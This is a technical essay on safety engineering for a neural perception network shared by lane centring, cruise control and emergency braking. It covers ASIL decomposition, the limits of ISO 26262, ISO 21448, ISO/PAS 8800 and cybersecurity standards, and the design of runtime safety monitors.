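Moving the software to another vehicle can have a similar effect. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) compared driver-assistance hazards on city buses and light vehicles in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*. Most ratings were similar, partly because a bus driver's training offset the greater danger to standing passengers and pedestrians. Steering hazards were the exception, rated ASIL C for buses and ASIL B for light vehicles.

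### One wrong output, several functions

A single error in the lane path can affect all three functions in the example car, even if each function's own software works correctly. Lane centring steers towards the wrong place, cruise control may follow a vehicle in the next lane, and AEB may dismiss an obstacle because it seems to be outside the car's path.

This weakens a common way of analysing risk, in which engineers examine each function separately and ask how the driver would handle its malfunction. Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, explain that this is possible in a conventional car because the driver coordinates its functions. They consider the approach less suitable when functions depend heavily on each other, and they list shared sensors among the challenges. In the example car, a driver might easily correct a slight steering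 error or a shrinking gap on its own, but noticing and correcting both within two seconds is harder. Separate controllability ratings for lane centring and cruise control would not reflect that.

Sharing also means that designers can no longer make errors fall on the safe side, as they often do. In ZVEI's steering-lock example, a false reading of "moving" is only a nuisance, so the designer can concentrate on preventing a false reading of "stationary". In the example car, errors in the distance estimate are unsafe in both directions. If the network overestimates the distance, cruise control closes the gap, and if it underestimates the distance, AEB may brake hard on a clear road with another car close behind. Shifting the estimate in either direction would protect one function but make the other less safe.

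The carmaker has three main ways to deal with the requirement on the network, and it can combine them. It can split the requirement with another element, have the receiving functions check the data, or develop the network to the full ASIL.

### Splitting the requirement

ASIL decomposition splits a safety requirement into two redundant ones on sufficiently independent elements, so that each may carry a lower ASIL. Mohan lists the permitted splits:

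| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level before the split. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original level. The sum is a useful memory aid, but it doesn't measure the probability of failure, because an ASIL specifies how rigorously engineers must work.

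*A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) points out that each element in the split must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself. Both elements must also serve the same safety goal and lead to the same safe state, according to the conference talk *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011). They must be sufficiently independent, so the carmaker has to address common-cause failures as well as cascading ones. Without that independence, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The carmaker would then have to develop both elements to ASIL D.

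The usual motive for decomposition is cost, because work to a lower ASIL generally takes less labour, time and tooling. Mohan adds that some elements are too complex to meet a high ASIL, and that some come from outside an ISO 26262 process. Both may well be true of a perception network, which makes decomposition especially attractive for it.

#### Sharing the load: B(D) with B(D)

In the example car, the network could supply one lane path at ASIL B while a second camera and a different program supplied another, also at ASIL B. If the two paths disagreed, the car would warn the driver and hand back the steering. The carmaker could also use C(D) with A(D) and assign A(D) to the network. In both cases the network still needs an ASIL, so the carmaker has to apply ISO 26262's development methods to it.

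Engineers already think about perception this way. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner described running several algorithms on different sensors in parallel so that "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian", with the aim of setting reasonable requirements for each component. But the argument works only if the misses rarely coincide, and two cameras facing the same low sun may well fail together.

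Redundancy can also be lost in use. Mohan describes a hypothetical camera and radar that monitor the same area, but water spray makes the camera ineffective 40% of the time in some markets. During that time, the car depends on the radar alone, which has only the reduced ASIL assigned to it in the split. Moving the camera to avoid the spray could affect the recognition software and the cabling, and adding a wiper would require its own control logic and safety requirements. This is a good reason to plan the split before the sensors and their positions are fixed.

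Adding networks does not by itself lower the ASIL either. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, consider three or more redundant networks with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. They suggest treating a simultaneous error in all of them like the triple hardware faults that ISO 26262 regards as safe. But they acknowledge that decomposition is the only method they know for reducing the ASIL after the hazard analysis, so each network might still need measures against systematic failures at the original level.

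#### Leaving the network at QM: D(D) with QM(D)

This split lets the network stay at QM, but the other element must then meet the whole requirement alone, because the safety argument cannot rely on a QM element.

Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side when the car is centred. The network places the lane path 1 metre too far to the right. Lane centring follows this path exactly, so the car crosses the right lane line by 0.15 metres.

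A checking element developed to ASIL D could then compare the car's position with the network's path. If it finds no deviation, it lets the steering continue. Even when the checker works correctly, it shows only that the car is following the reported path, while the requirement is to stay in the lane. Following the path keeps the car in the lane only if the network has reported the path correctly, so the ASIL D requirement still applies to the network.

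An element that takes the D(D) share of this requirement therefore needs its own information about where the lane is, and its own software to interpret that information, both independent of the network. Both must meet ASIL D unless the carmaker splits the requirement again.

The car still needs the network to trace the lane smoothly through bends and far ahead. The ASIL D element only has to detect that the car is about to leave the lane and trigger a safe response, so it can be much cruder than the network, as long as it detects the danger in time without relying on the network.

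Some requirements can be enforced without perceiving the road. For example, a limiter can use the steering command alone to ensure that lane centring never steers so hard that the driver cannot override it. The network could then stay at QM for that requirement. Morikawa and Matsubara generalise this arrangement, saying that the carmaker can treat the learned component as not safety-related if there is a sufficiently independent monitor at the original ASIL. Their monitor may check the component's output or feedback from the actuators. This works well for the steering limit, but neither signal alone is enough to detect that a plausible lane path is in the wrong place.

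The wording of the requirement thus largely determines how much separate perception the car needs. A torque limit protects an attentive driver, who can take over when the car drifts, but it does not keep the car in its lane if the driver is looking elsewhere. A carmaker that chooses this less demanding requirement is therefore relying on the driver's attention.

### Checking the data on arrival

The receiving function can also check the data before using them. ZVEI recommends this where data for a safety calculation pass through QM software. In its example, a speed message reads 0 km/h 20 milliseconds after one that read 100 km/h. A real change that fast would require a deceleration of about 1,400 metres per second squared, roughly 140 times the acceleration of gravity, so the receiver can safely treat the new value as wrong.

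Such a check may need only a few lines of code, developed to the receiver's ASIL, and the previous value for comparison. But ZVEI recommends it against a single sporadic fault, where drivers or communication software might have corrupted a measurement that was originally sound. The example car's network produces the distance itself rather than passing on a measurement, so an error can be present from the start and persist from image to image.

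Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 50%. The lead vehicle is 60 metres away and getting closer at 10 metres per second, but the network reports 90 metres and an approach of 15 metres per second. At 30 images per second, the reported distance falls by 0.5 metres per image instead of 0.33. Either change is ordinary in traffic, so a check for sudden jumps would not detect the error.

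Engineers can check a perception network's output against rules about the world. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. This rule removes some false detections, but it cannot catch a pedestrian the network missed, because there is no output to test.

Comparing the network's output with another source is a stronger check. If a radar measures 60 metres when the network reports 90, the receiver can detect that at least one of them is wrong. But if the safety argument depends on the radar to reveal the network's errors, the radar carries part of the safety requirement. The carmaker has then effectively decomposed the requirement and must meet the same conditions of independence and sufficient capability.

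Separate checks in each function can also produce conflicting results. Cruise control might reject a distance that AEB accepts, perhaps because their limits differ. The functions would then act on inconsistent information about the road, although consistency was one of the reasons for sharing the network. A common check avoids this, but it becomes another shared element and takes on the strictest ASIL of the functions that rely on it.

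### Developing the network to the required ASIL

If the carmaker neither moves the requirement elsewhere nor finds an adequate check, the network itself must meet it. ZVEI accepts that software sometimes has to be relied on to work as specified because no adequate safety mechanism is possible. It thinks this can be justified if the element is limited in size and complexity, but deliberately gives no exact limits. A network with millions of learned values is hard to present as a small, simple element.

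A carmaker that buys the network from a supplier must still show that it suits the car. ISO 26262 allows suppliers to develop a "safety element out of context", a general-purpose part designed for assumed requirements in an assumed environment. ZVEI explains that the carmaker must check those assumptions against the actual car and, if they do not match, add safety measures or choose another part. In the example car, the carmaker would have to do this for each of the three functions, because a distance output developed for cruise control on motorways might not suit AEB in a city.

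ISO 26262 also requires specific evidence about the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists this evidence as software safety requirements, unit verification, integration tests and tests of the finished embedded software. The methods for producing it are in Part 6 and assume that a person wrote the program.

#### Why Part 6 fits neural networks poorly

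Salay and his co-authors examined this problem in the 2011 edition. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units, and judged whether each of the 34 could work for machine learning. About 40% could not. One of these is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained network. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting because nobody can read a network's learned values that way. Others transfer directly. For example, engineers can inject faults by breaking connections in the network, and test extreme inputs without knowing how the network works inside.

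The missing techniques are probably a smaller problem than Part 6's use of the V-model, in which engineers specify what a component must do, refine the specification step by step, and verify each step against the one before. A steering limiter fits this model because its specification can state the maximum torque. No one has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples, which cover only some of the situations it will encounter. The 2017 paper argues that a training set cannot replace a specification and that training does not count as verification.

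In a follow-up report, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of Part 6 remains usable. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
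| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually has both problems. A method is usable only if neither problem rules it out, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods could remain. These percentages count methods and do not measure safety. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, therefore criticise the 2017 analysis for not showing how well the remaining techniques deal with failures specific to machine learning.

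Retraining a shared network adds to the difficulty. Morikawa and Matsubara note that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in fine detail, so they must validate the whole learned system again. If the example car's developers retrain the network to recognise worn lane markings, the shared early layers may change, which may also change the distance estimates. The developers would then have to test cruise control and AEB again, even if they only wanted to improve lane centring.

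#### What newer proposals change

The 2017 paper recommended describing techniques by their purpose, so that developers could use any mature method that makes software clearer. It also recommended partial specifications for perception. It argued that better training data was unlikely to be enough for high ASILs and called for fault tolerance, such as two differently trained pedestrian recognisers whose disagreement reveals a possible error.

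Radlak and colleagues wanted to keep ISO 26262's existing structure. They assigned machine-learning tasks, such as specifying the training data, to the documents the standard already requires, and illustrated this with a lane-detection system. Their process starts with defining the vehicle function, well before Part 6. Starting there is particularly sensible for a shared network because its data requirements depend on every function it will serve.

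ISO took a third route and published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. It covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain, complements ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies both documents to a system that estimates a battery's charge. It places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and ordinary software under ISO 26262, even when that software is part of the AI system. In the example car, the code that resizes camera images would stay under ISO 26262, and the network that interprets them would fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

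The new document addresses weaknesses that Part 6 does not. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that, of the standards reviewed, the new document gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks, and that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. The paper still concludes that the standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

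Another proposal is to get more of the evidence from a monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an AI component's behaviour against formal rules while the system runs, and presents it as the safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires. Engineers can verify such rules much more easily than a network, but they still have to write rules that capture the dangerous errors, which brings back the problem of specifying perception.

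The hardest step may be deciding how good the network has to be. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. They argue that existing standards do not cover this step for systems that let the driver look away from the road. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in safety cases for automated driving, where the requirements are for the vehicle but the evidence is about the perception component. They propose a template for an argument that connects the two.

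The example car would need such an argument for each function. An average distance error of 5% might be good enough for cruise control, which can correct its speed over several seconds. It would be a poor target for AEB, because the average can be 5% even when rare errors are large enough to cause a crash.

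## Does ISO 26262 cover a neural network that runs correctly but sees wrongly?

ISO 26262 covers the chip that runs the example car's network, the code around the network, and any fault that corrupts the network's output. It is much less clear whether the standard covers a wrong distance estimate produced by a network that runs exactly as its developers built it. The answer depends on the definition of "failure". Four other documents cover some of what ISO 26262 leaves out.

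Suppose a truck is standing in the lane, and a printed pattern on its rear makes the network report every distance 15 metres too long. The example car approaches at 20 metres per second. AEB brakes at 8 metres per second squared once the reported distance leaves 1.5 seconds until impact, which is 30 metres at this speed. With correct distances, the car stops in 25 metres, 5 metres short of the truck. With the pattern, AEB starts braking only 15 metres from the truck, and the car hits it at about 46 km/h. The numbers are illustrative, but a collision like this can happen even when no component breaks, no program crashes and no message goes missing.

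### Fault, error and failure

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), which is part of ISO 26262, describes malfunctions as a progression from fault to error to failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. An error is a difference between a value and the correct value. A failure occurs when the element no longer does what it should. For example, a damaged memory cell (fault) changes the camera's stored focal length from 1,000 to 1,500 pixels (error), and the network's software then outputs distances that are 50% too long (failure).

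The error in the truck example is that the reported distance is 15 metres too long, but the fault is harder to identify. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, includes a note that an error can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. A strange pattern on a truck is plausibly such a condition, so the network can produce an error without having a fault.

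Whether the network has also failed depends on the edition of ISO 26262. The older definition of failure refers to performing a function "as required". A note that Ansys reproduces distinguishes this from performing it as specified, so an element can meet a wrong specification and still fail. Under this definition, the network has failed if AEB requires a correct distance. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, attributes a narrower definition to the 2018 edition, in which a failure is the termination of an intended behaviour due to a fault manifestation. Under that definition, the wrong distance is a failure only if it results from a fault.

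One candidate is the set of values the network learned in training. These values are the same in every copy of the car and produce the wrong distance, much as a programming mistake would. A programmer can usually find and correct a mistake in a line of code, but nobody can point to the learned value that is wrong, and the same values give good distances on almost every other truck.

### Why nominal performance matters

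The 2011 edition excluded the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO gave adaptive cruise control as an example of a system with its own performance standards. The scope of the 2018 vocabulary omits this exclusion but still covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, a draft for the third edition, states the exclusion explicitly, as does the draft of Part 8.

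Nominal performance includes how quickly a working brake stops the car and how often a working perception network is wrong. Suppose the developers specify that 99.9% of the network's distance estimates must be within 5% of the true value. At 30 images per second, a network that meets this specification may still produce 108 estimates an hour that are off by more than 5%. ISO 26262 offers methods for ensuring that the network meets its specification, but it does not determine whether 99.9% is good enough for AEB.

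The same division applies to networks that don't use cameras. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, examine a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. They conclude that ISO 26262 covers the hardware and software that run such a model but not failures peculiar to the model, such as those caused by inadequate data.

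### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses hazards that occur without faults. According to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation, including emergency braking, and mentions machine learning as particularly relevant.

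Its central term is functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is an omission or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as a cruise control rule that lets the car follow too closely. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range. Either can exist for years without consequences until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it.

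In an ISO 21448 example similar to the truck one, an AEB system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. In the truck example, the pattern would be the triggering condition, and the network's sensitivity to it would be the performance insufficiency. The standard calls the resulting wrong distance an output insufficiency because it arises in one element and contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

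ISO also distinguishes single-point from multiple-point insufficiencies. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour, as the network's does if AEB has no other source of distance. A multiple-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. Adding a radar might make the network's insufficiency a multiple-point one, if the radar measures the truck correctly and AEB uses its measurement.

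ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, evaluate the hazards and reduce the risk. They can improve the system, restrict when it operates or hand control to the driver. They test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for problems after the car goes on sale. The remaining risk must meet an acceptance criterion, which might come from accident statistics or a comparison with something drivers already handle. For example, the standard suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind.

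An ASIL governs how engineers work, while an acceptance criterion limits the risk that may remain. A network can therefore be developed rigorously and still be too inaccurate, or be accurate enough but lack the evidence that ISO 26262 requires.

### What the AI document adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the division between the older standards. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards, so engineers must know that a late AEB intervention is dangerous before applying ISO/PAS 8800.

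They then derive AI safety requirements. For the example car, one requirement might limit how often the network overestimates the distance to a stationary vehicle by more than 10%, and another might define the lighting, weather and vehicle types for which that limit applies. The requirements determine what training and test data the developers collect. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a lifecycle that continues through verification and validation to monitoring on the road, and in which a modified AI system needs new approval before release.

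Scholz and colleagues describe the causal chain behind this lifecycle. Poor development leaves the model lacking in a property such as robustness, which leads to wrong outputs. For example, if the training images contained only plain trucks, the network might rely on cues that a printed pattern disrupts. The developers could respond with more varied data, a different network or a check that runs while the car is driving. They can use the chain to decide where to look for causes, but training on a diverse set of trucks does not rule out another pattern causing the same error.

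ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when AI is the safety mechanism, so a learned monitor would need AI safety requirements too. But ISO acknowledges that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. The document therefore mainly helps each project build its own safety argument. This approach is realistic, but two carmakers can both follow the document and demand very different levels of accuracy.

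### When the error is deliberate

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, security engineers start by working out what an attacker could damage and by what route. They rate the harm and the feasibility of the attack, then reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk. To get type approval in countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity and must show that it has assessed and treated the risks to the vehicle type.

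ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Its overview of hazards assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, such as other road users, roadside infrastructure and weather, to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, among others. The pattern on the truck fits both descriptions because it is part of the surroundings and somebody may have put it there to exploit a weakness.

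The misuse category in ISO 21448 doesn't clearly cover the printed pattern either. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system, but its definition excludes use intended to cause harm. Whoever printed the pattern is also not using the car's system in any ordinary sense.

The five documents treat the same 15-metre error as follows. The entries for ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 apply if someone placed the pattern deliberately and doing so counts as a cyberattack.

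| Document | Name for the event | Main demand | Left to other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A failure, if a fault caused it | Meet the distance requirement at its ASIL, and control failures | Nominal performance |
| ISO 21448 | An output insufficiency, activated by a triggering condition | Reduce the risk until it meets an acceptance criterion | Faults and cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An output insufficiency of an AI element | Set AI safety requirements and support them with data, tests and monitoring | Hazard and risk analysis |
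| ISO/SAE 21434 | A threat scenario that came true | Rate the attack's harm and feasibility, and treat the risk | Errors that nobody intended |
| UN Regulation 155 | A cyberattack | Manage cybersecurity, and assess and treat risks to the vehicle type | Detailed engineering methods |

### Failure, insufficiency or attack?

An engineer can defend three different classifications of the truck error. They matter because freedom from interference concerns only failures.

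#### A failure with an outside root cause

The argument for calling the error a failure is that the network violated a requirement not to report a vehicle as much farther away than it is, and an element that cannot do what its function requires has failed. The 2018 definition of a cascading failure allows the root cause to lie outside the element, so the pattern can be that cause. The network's wrong distance then prevented AEB from braking in time, so on this argument the error is a cascading failure and the network and AEB lack freedom from interference.

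The second premise, that violating the requirement amounts to a failure, is the weakest. If a failure needs a fault, an outside root cause is not enough. Water in a connector causes a fault inside the car, but a printed pattern causes only an unusual image. A defender of the argument can answer that the network's learned values are the fault. ISO gives this answer some support by acknowledging that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, although it insists that they need their own measures.

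The last premise also has a problem. AEB's software braked exactly when it should have for the distance it received. AEB failed only if we judge it by its purpose of avoiding a collision rather than by its specification.

If wrong judgements count as failures, every perception network fails regularly. A carmaker could still claim freedom from interference for the functions that use one if another source of distance measurements reliably caught the dangerous errors, because the definition rules out only failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Counting wrong judgements as failures does make the claim harder to support, which may be appropriate when AEB relies on the network.

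#### An insufficiency

Most published guidance assigns this error to ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and the hardware and software worked as the developers built them. The error arose because a condition in the scene activated a limitation of the network. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch reached this conclusion for wrong network outputs in general. They listed adversarial patches under the "brittleness" of neural networks, alongside noise and bad weather.

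ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition by the driving scenario, not by anyone's intentions, so engineers would have to analyse an advertisement on a truck that happened to confuse the network in the same way. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, but it would be odd to stop the analysis because someone made the artwork with malicious intent.

The evidence is a harder problem. Suppose a test fleet drives 1 million kilometres and never encounters a pattern that misleads AEB. Engineers can then be 95% confident that cars driving under the same conditions would encounter such patterns fewer than about 3 times per million kilometres. That estimate no longer applies if an attacker puts a pattern beside a road that 20,000 cars use every day. In discussing rare natural situations, Willers and colleagues make the related statistical point that performance on test data carries over only if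 the test data resemble what the network will meet later. An attacker chooses images because the network handles them badly.

#### A security event

If somebody placed the pattern to cause a crash, security engineers can reasonably treat it as their problem. On this view, the network's sensitivity is a vulnerability that the pattern exploits, and ISO 21448 assigns such attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. Security engineers also have a better starting point than accident statistics, because they consider what a capable attacker could do rather than how often the event has happened.

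But it is debatable whether sensitivity to a pattern is a "vehicle security vulnerability". The attacker needs no password and sends no message to the car. Encryption and authentication would not help, because the camera receives light from a real truck. The remedy is likely to be better perception or an additional sensor, which returns the problem to the safety engineers.

The classification also depends on whether the pattern was deliberate, which the car cannot detect. An accidental pattern and a deliberate one can produce the same image, wrong distance and crash. If one team analyses only accidents and another only attacks on the car's computers and networks, the pattern on the truck may go unanalysed.

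### A complete argument with the hazard still there

A carmaker might argue that, in the example car, no failure of the network can cause AEB to fail in a way that violates a safety requirement. Every test passes. The memory partitions, execution budgets and end-to-end protection work, and AEB switches off and warns the driver if the network crashes.

A reviewer then presents the truck as a counterexample. The effect on the argument depends on the classification:

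| Classification of the wrong distance | Effect on the freedom-from-interference argument | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The argument is incomplete, because the network's failure spreads to AEB | Prevent the error, or detect it and limit its effect |
| Insufficiency | The argument can be complete, because no failure has spread | Show under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 that the remaining risk is acceptable |
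| Security event | The argument can be complete, because no failure has spread | Assess and treat the attack under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |

A freedom-from-interference argument can therefore be formally complete even though the car still hits the truck at 46 km/h. The carmaker can get this result without hiding anything or misusing the definition, simply by classifying the wrong distance as an insufficiency, as most guidance does.

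Independence also rules out only failures, which is more worrying. If one pattern deceives both the network and a camera-based monitor, and neither counts as having failed, the pair can still meet the standard's definition of independence. A carmaker might then use that independence to justify an ASIL decomposition, even though a single pattern defeats both elements.

The safety case should not be considered complete at this point, because ISO says acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. Each team may finish its own document and assume that another team has dealt with the truck. ISO allows engineers to draw on both standards when they derive requirements, so it is sensible to trace every dangerous wrong output through the car as if it were a failure, however they classify it later. They would then find the shared camera and the shared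 distance even if they went on to treat the risk under ISO 21448.

Willers and colleagues warn that fault tree analysis and common cause analysis, two standard ways of finding such dependencies, are harder to do when a network's decisions are difficult to explain. Engineers can see that two elements use the same camera, but it is harder to see that two differently trained networks respond to the same feature of an image.

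### A QM function that still needed a risk assessment

The classification can matter even when ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL. In their February 2026 paper, Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on certain roads, such as motorways with clear lane markings. Perception software, which they treat as a QM component, helps decide whether the car is on such a road.

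In this scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road next to a real motorway. The software wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The feature then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. Nobody has attacked the car, and nothing in it has broken. A cause tree traces the error to a possible weakness in what the software learned.

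The authors analysed the activation twice. Under ISO 26262, they chose S2, E2 and C2, which produced the QM rating mentioned earlier, and they required no safe state. Under ISO 21448, they again chose S2 and C2, but found that the hazard needed a residual-risk assessment.

The results differ because the second analysis does not use exposure. Under ISO 26262, a serious hazard can be rated QM if the driving situation is rare. Under ISO 21448, as the paper describes it, severity and controllability above zero are enough to require a closer look at the remaining risk. The QM rating is also sensitive to the exposure estimate. With S2 and C2 unchanged, E3 would give ASIL A and E4 would give ASIL B. E2 might be too low for someone who commutes on a road beside a motorway.

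The paper then simply assumes that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, in order to show the next step, a requirement to use diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road. It derives nine requirements for the perception software from this one. For example, the software must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and slow down in a controlled way.

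These numbers illustrate a method, and the authors call the example a proof of concept. Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications, so an accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one in that time. Another requirement is that the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts too far from the map, but slowing that much could itself be dangerous on a motorway.

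The paper also gives a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would therefore meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event, and the paper contains no measurements that could show whether this is the case.

The wording of the threshold is also inconsistent. In some places the paper requires further assessment if severity *or* controllability is above zero, and in others only if both are. This makes no difference to an S2/C2 hazard, but a hazard with severe consequences that people can generally control (S2 and C0) would need further assessment only under the first version.

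All four authors work for Qualcomm, which sells chips for driver assistance and so has a commercial interest in how the industry assesses such systems. But they call for more analysis of QM components, which would mean more work for suppliers too. The paper shows by logic that a QM rating under ISO 26262 does not remove the need for an assessment under ISO 21448. It provides no evidence of how often real perception software makes this mistake or whether diverse sensing would prevent it.

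### What the third edition may change

ISO is still working on the third edition of ISO 26262. The second working draft of the vocabulary reached stage 20.60 (close of comments) in March 2026, and the draft of Part 7 has reached the same stage. Part 8 is further along and already in its ballot.

Little is public about how the new edition will treat machine learning. In January 2024, before any draft was available, UL forecast that it would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on the subject and add guidance on training data. Work on the new Part 6 began in October 2024. The published scopes of the draft Parts 1 and 7 do not mention machine learning and still refer only to malfunctioning behaviour. Unless that changes, a better Part 6 would help developers build the network more carefully, but ISO 26262 would still not determine how accurately the network must see. The 2018 version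 of Part 6, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024, remains current.

The related documents are also changing. A revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 already has an annex that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. The August 2024 draft of that annex adapts Part 4, on system development, and Part 6. DIN, the German standards body, lists two technical reports as projects begun in June 2026. They are to cover applications of ISO/PAS 8800 and ways of measuring AI safety.

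On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects to turn the AI document into a series of full international standards. The scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* refers to undesired vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors", whereas the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. If the final definition of an AI error is broad enough, the series would cover the wrong distance to the truck whether or not it counts as a failure.

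## What makes a safety monitor independent of the perception it checks?

The example car needs a way to detect the wrong distance to the truck before the crash, whichever standard covers that error. A safety monitor can detect the error only if it observes something that the error changes, and if the cause of the network's error does not also make the monitor miss it.

### What monitors observe

An error that is obvious at one point in a system may not be visible at another. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham (2022) therefore sorts monitors by whether they observe sensor data, messages between computers, or the relation between a controller's input and output. According to *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020), a monitor that observes the controller typically misses an attack on the sensor data,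 and vice versa. For example, a controller that receives a false distance and responds correctly to it appears to be working normally.

For a car with learned perception, four kinds of monitor matter most:

| Monitor | What it observes | Perception errors it can detect | Perception errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Whether software runs on time and in the right order | The network has crashed, frozen or fallen behind | Any wrong result that arrives on time |
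| Command limiter | The braking, steering or engine command | Errors that lead to an extreme command | Errors that lead to an ordinary command, or to none |
| Network monitor | The image, the network's internal values or its confidence | Some errors on unfamiliar or ambiguous images | Confident errors, especially on familiar-looking images |
| Scene monitor | The road, through another source | Wrong distances and missed or false objects, if the other source can measure them | Errors that both sources make |

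#### The computer

How much a watchdog can detect depends on where developers place the checkpoints. In an example from AUTOSAR, a program has a single checkpoint at its start, so the watchdog manager can confirm only that the program keeps starting on schedule. Checkpoints at every branch would also let it detect a wrong path through the code, but they would require a large and complex configuration.

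Even thorough supervision of timing and execution order reveals little about whether a neural network's output is correct, because a typical perception network performs the same calculations in the same order for every image. It passes the same checkpoints in about the same time whether it reports a distance of 30 metres or 45 metres.

A processor core also cannot reliably report its own internal faults, because the faulty core has to process the report. This limits AUTOSAR's core self-test, so designers put at least part of the watchdog in separate hardware.

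#### The command

A command limiter checks the car's commands without using any information about the road. If the network detects an obstacle that isn't there, a limit on automatic braking can make the unnecessary braking less severe. But a limiter can't protect against too little action. In the truck example, AEB should have braked and did not, and no braking at all is within any upper limit.

#### The network

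*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors designed to detect when a network is likely to be wrong. Some are part of the network, which developers train to estimate its own uncertainty or to decline to answer. Others are separate programs that examine the network's input, internal values or output.

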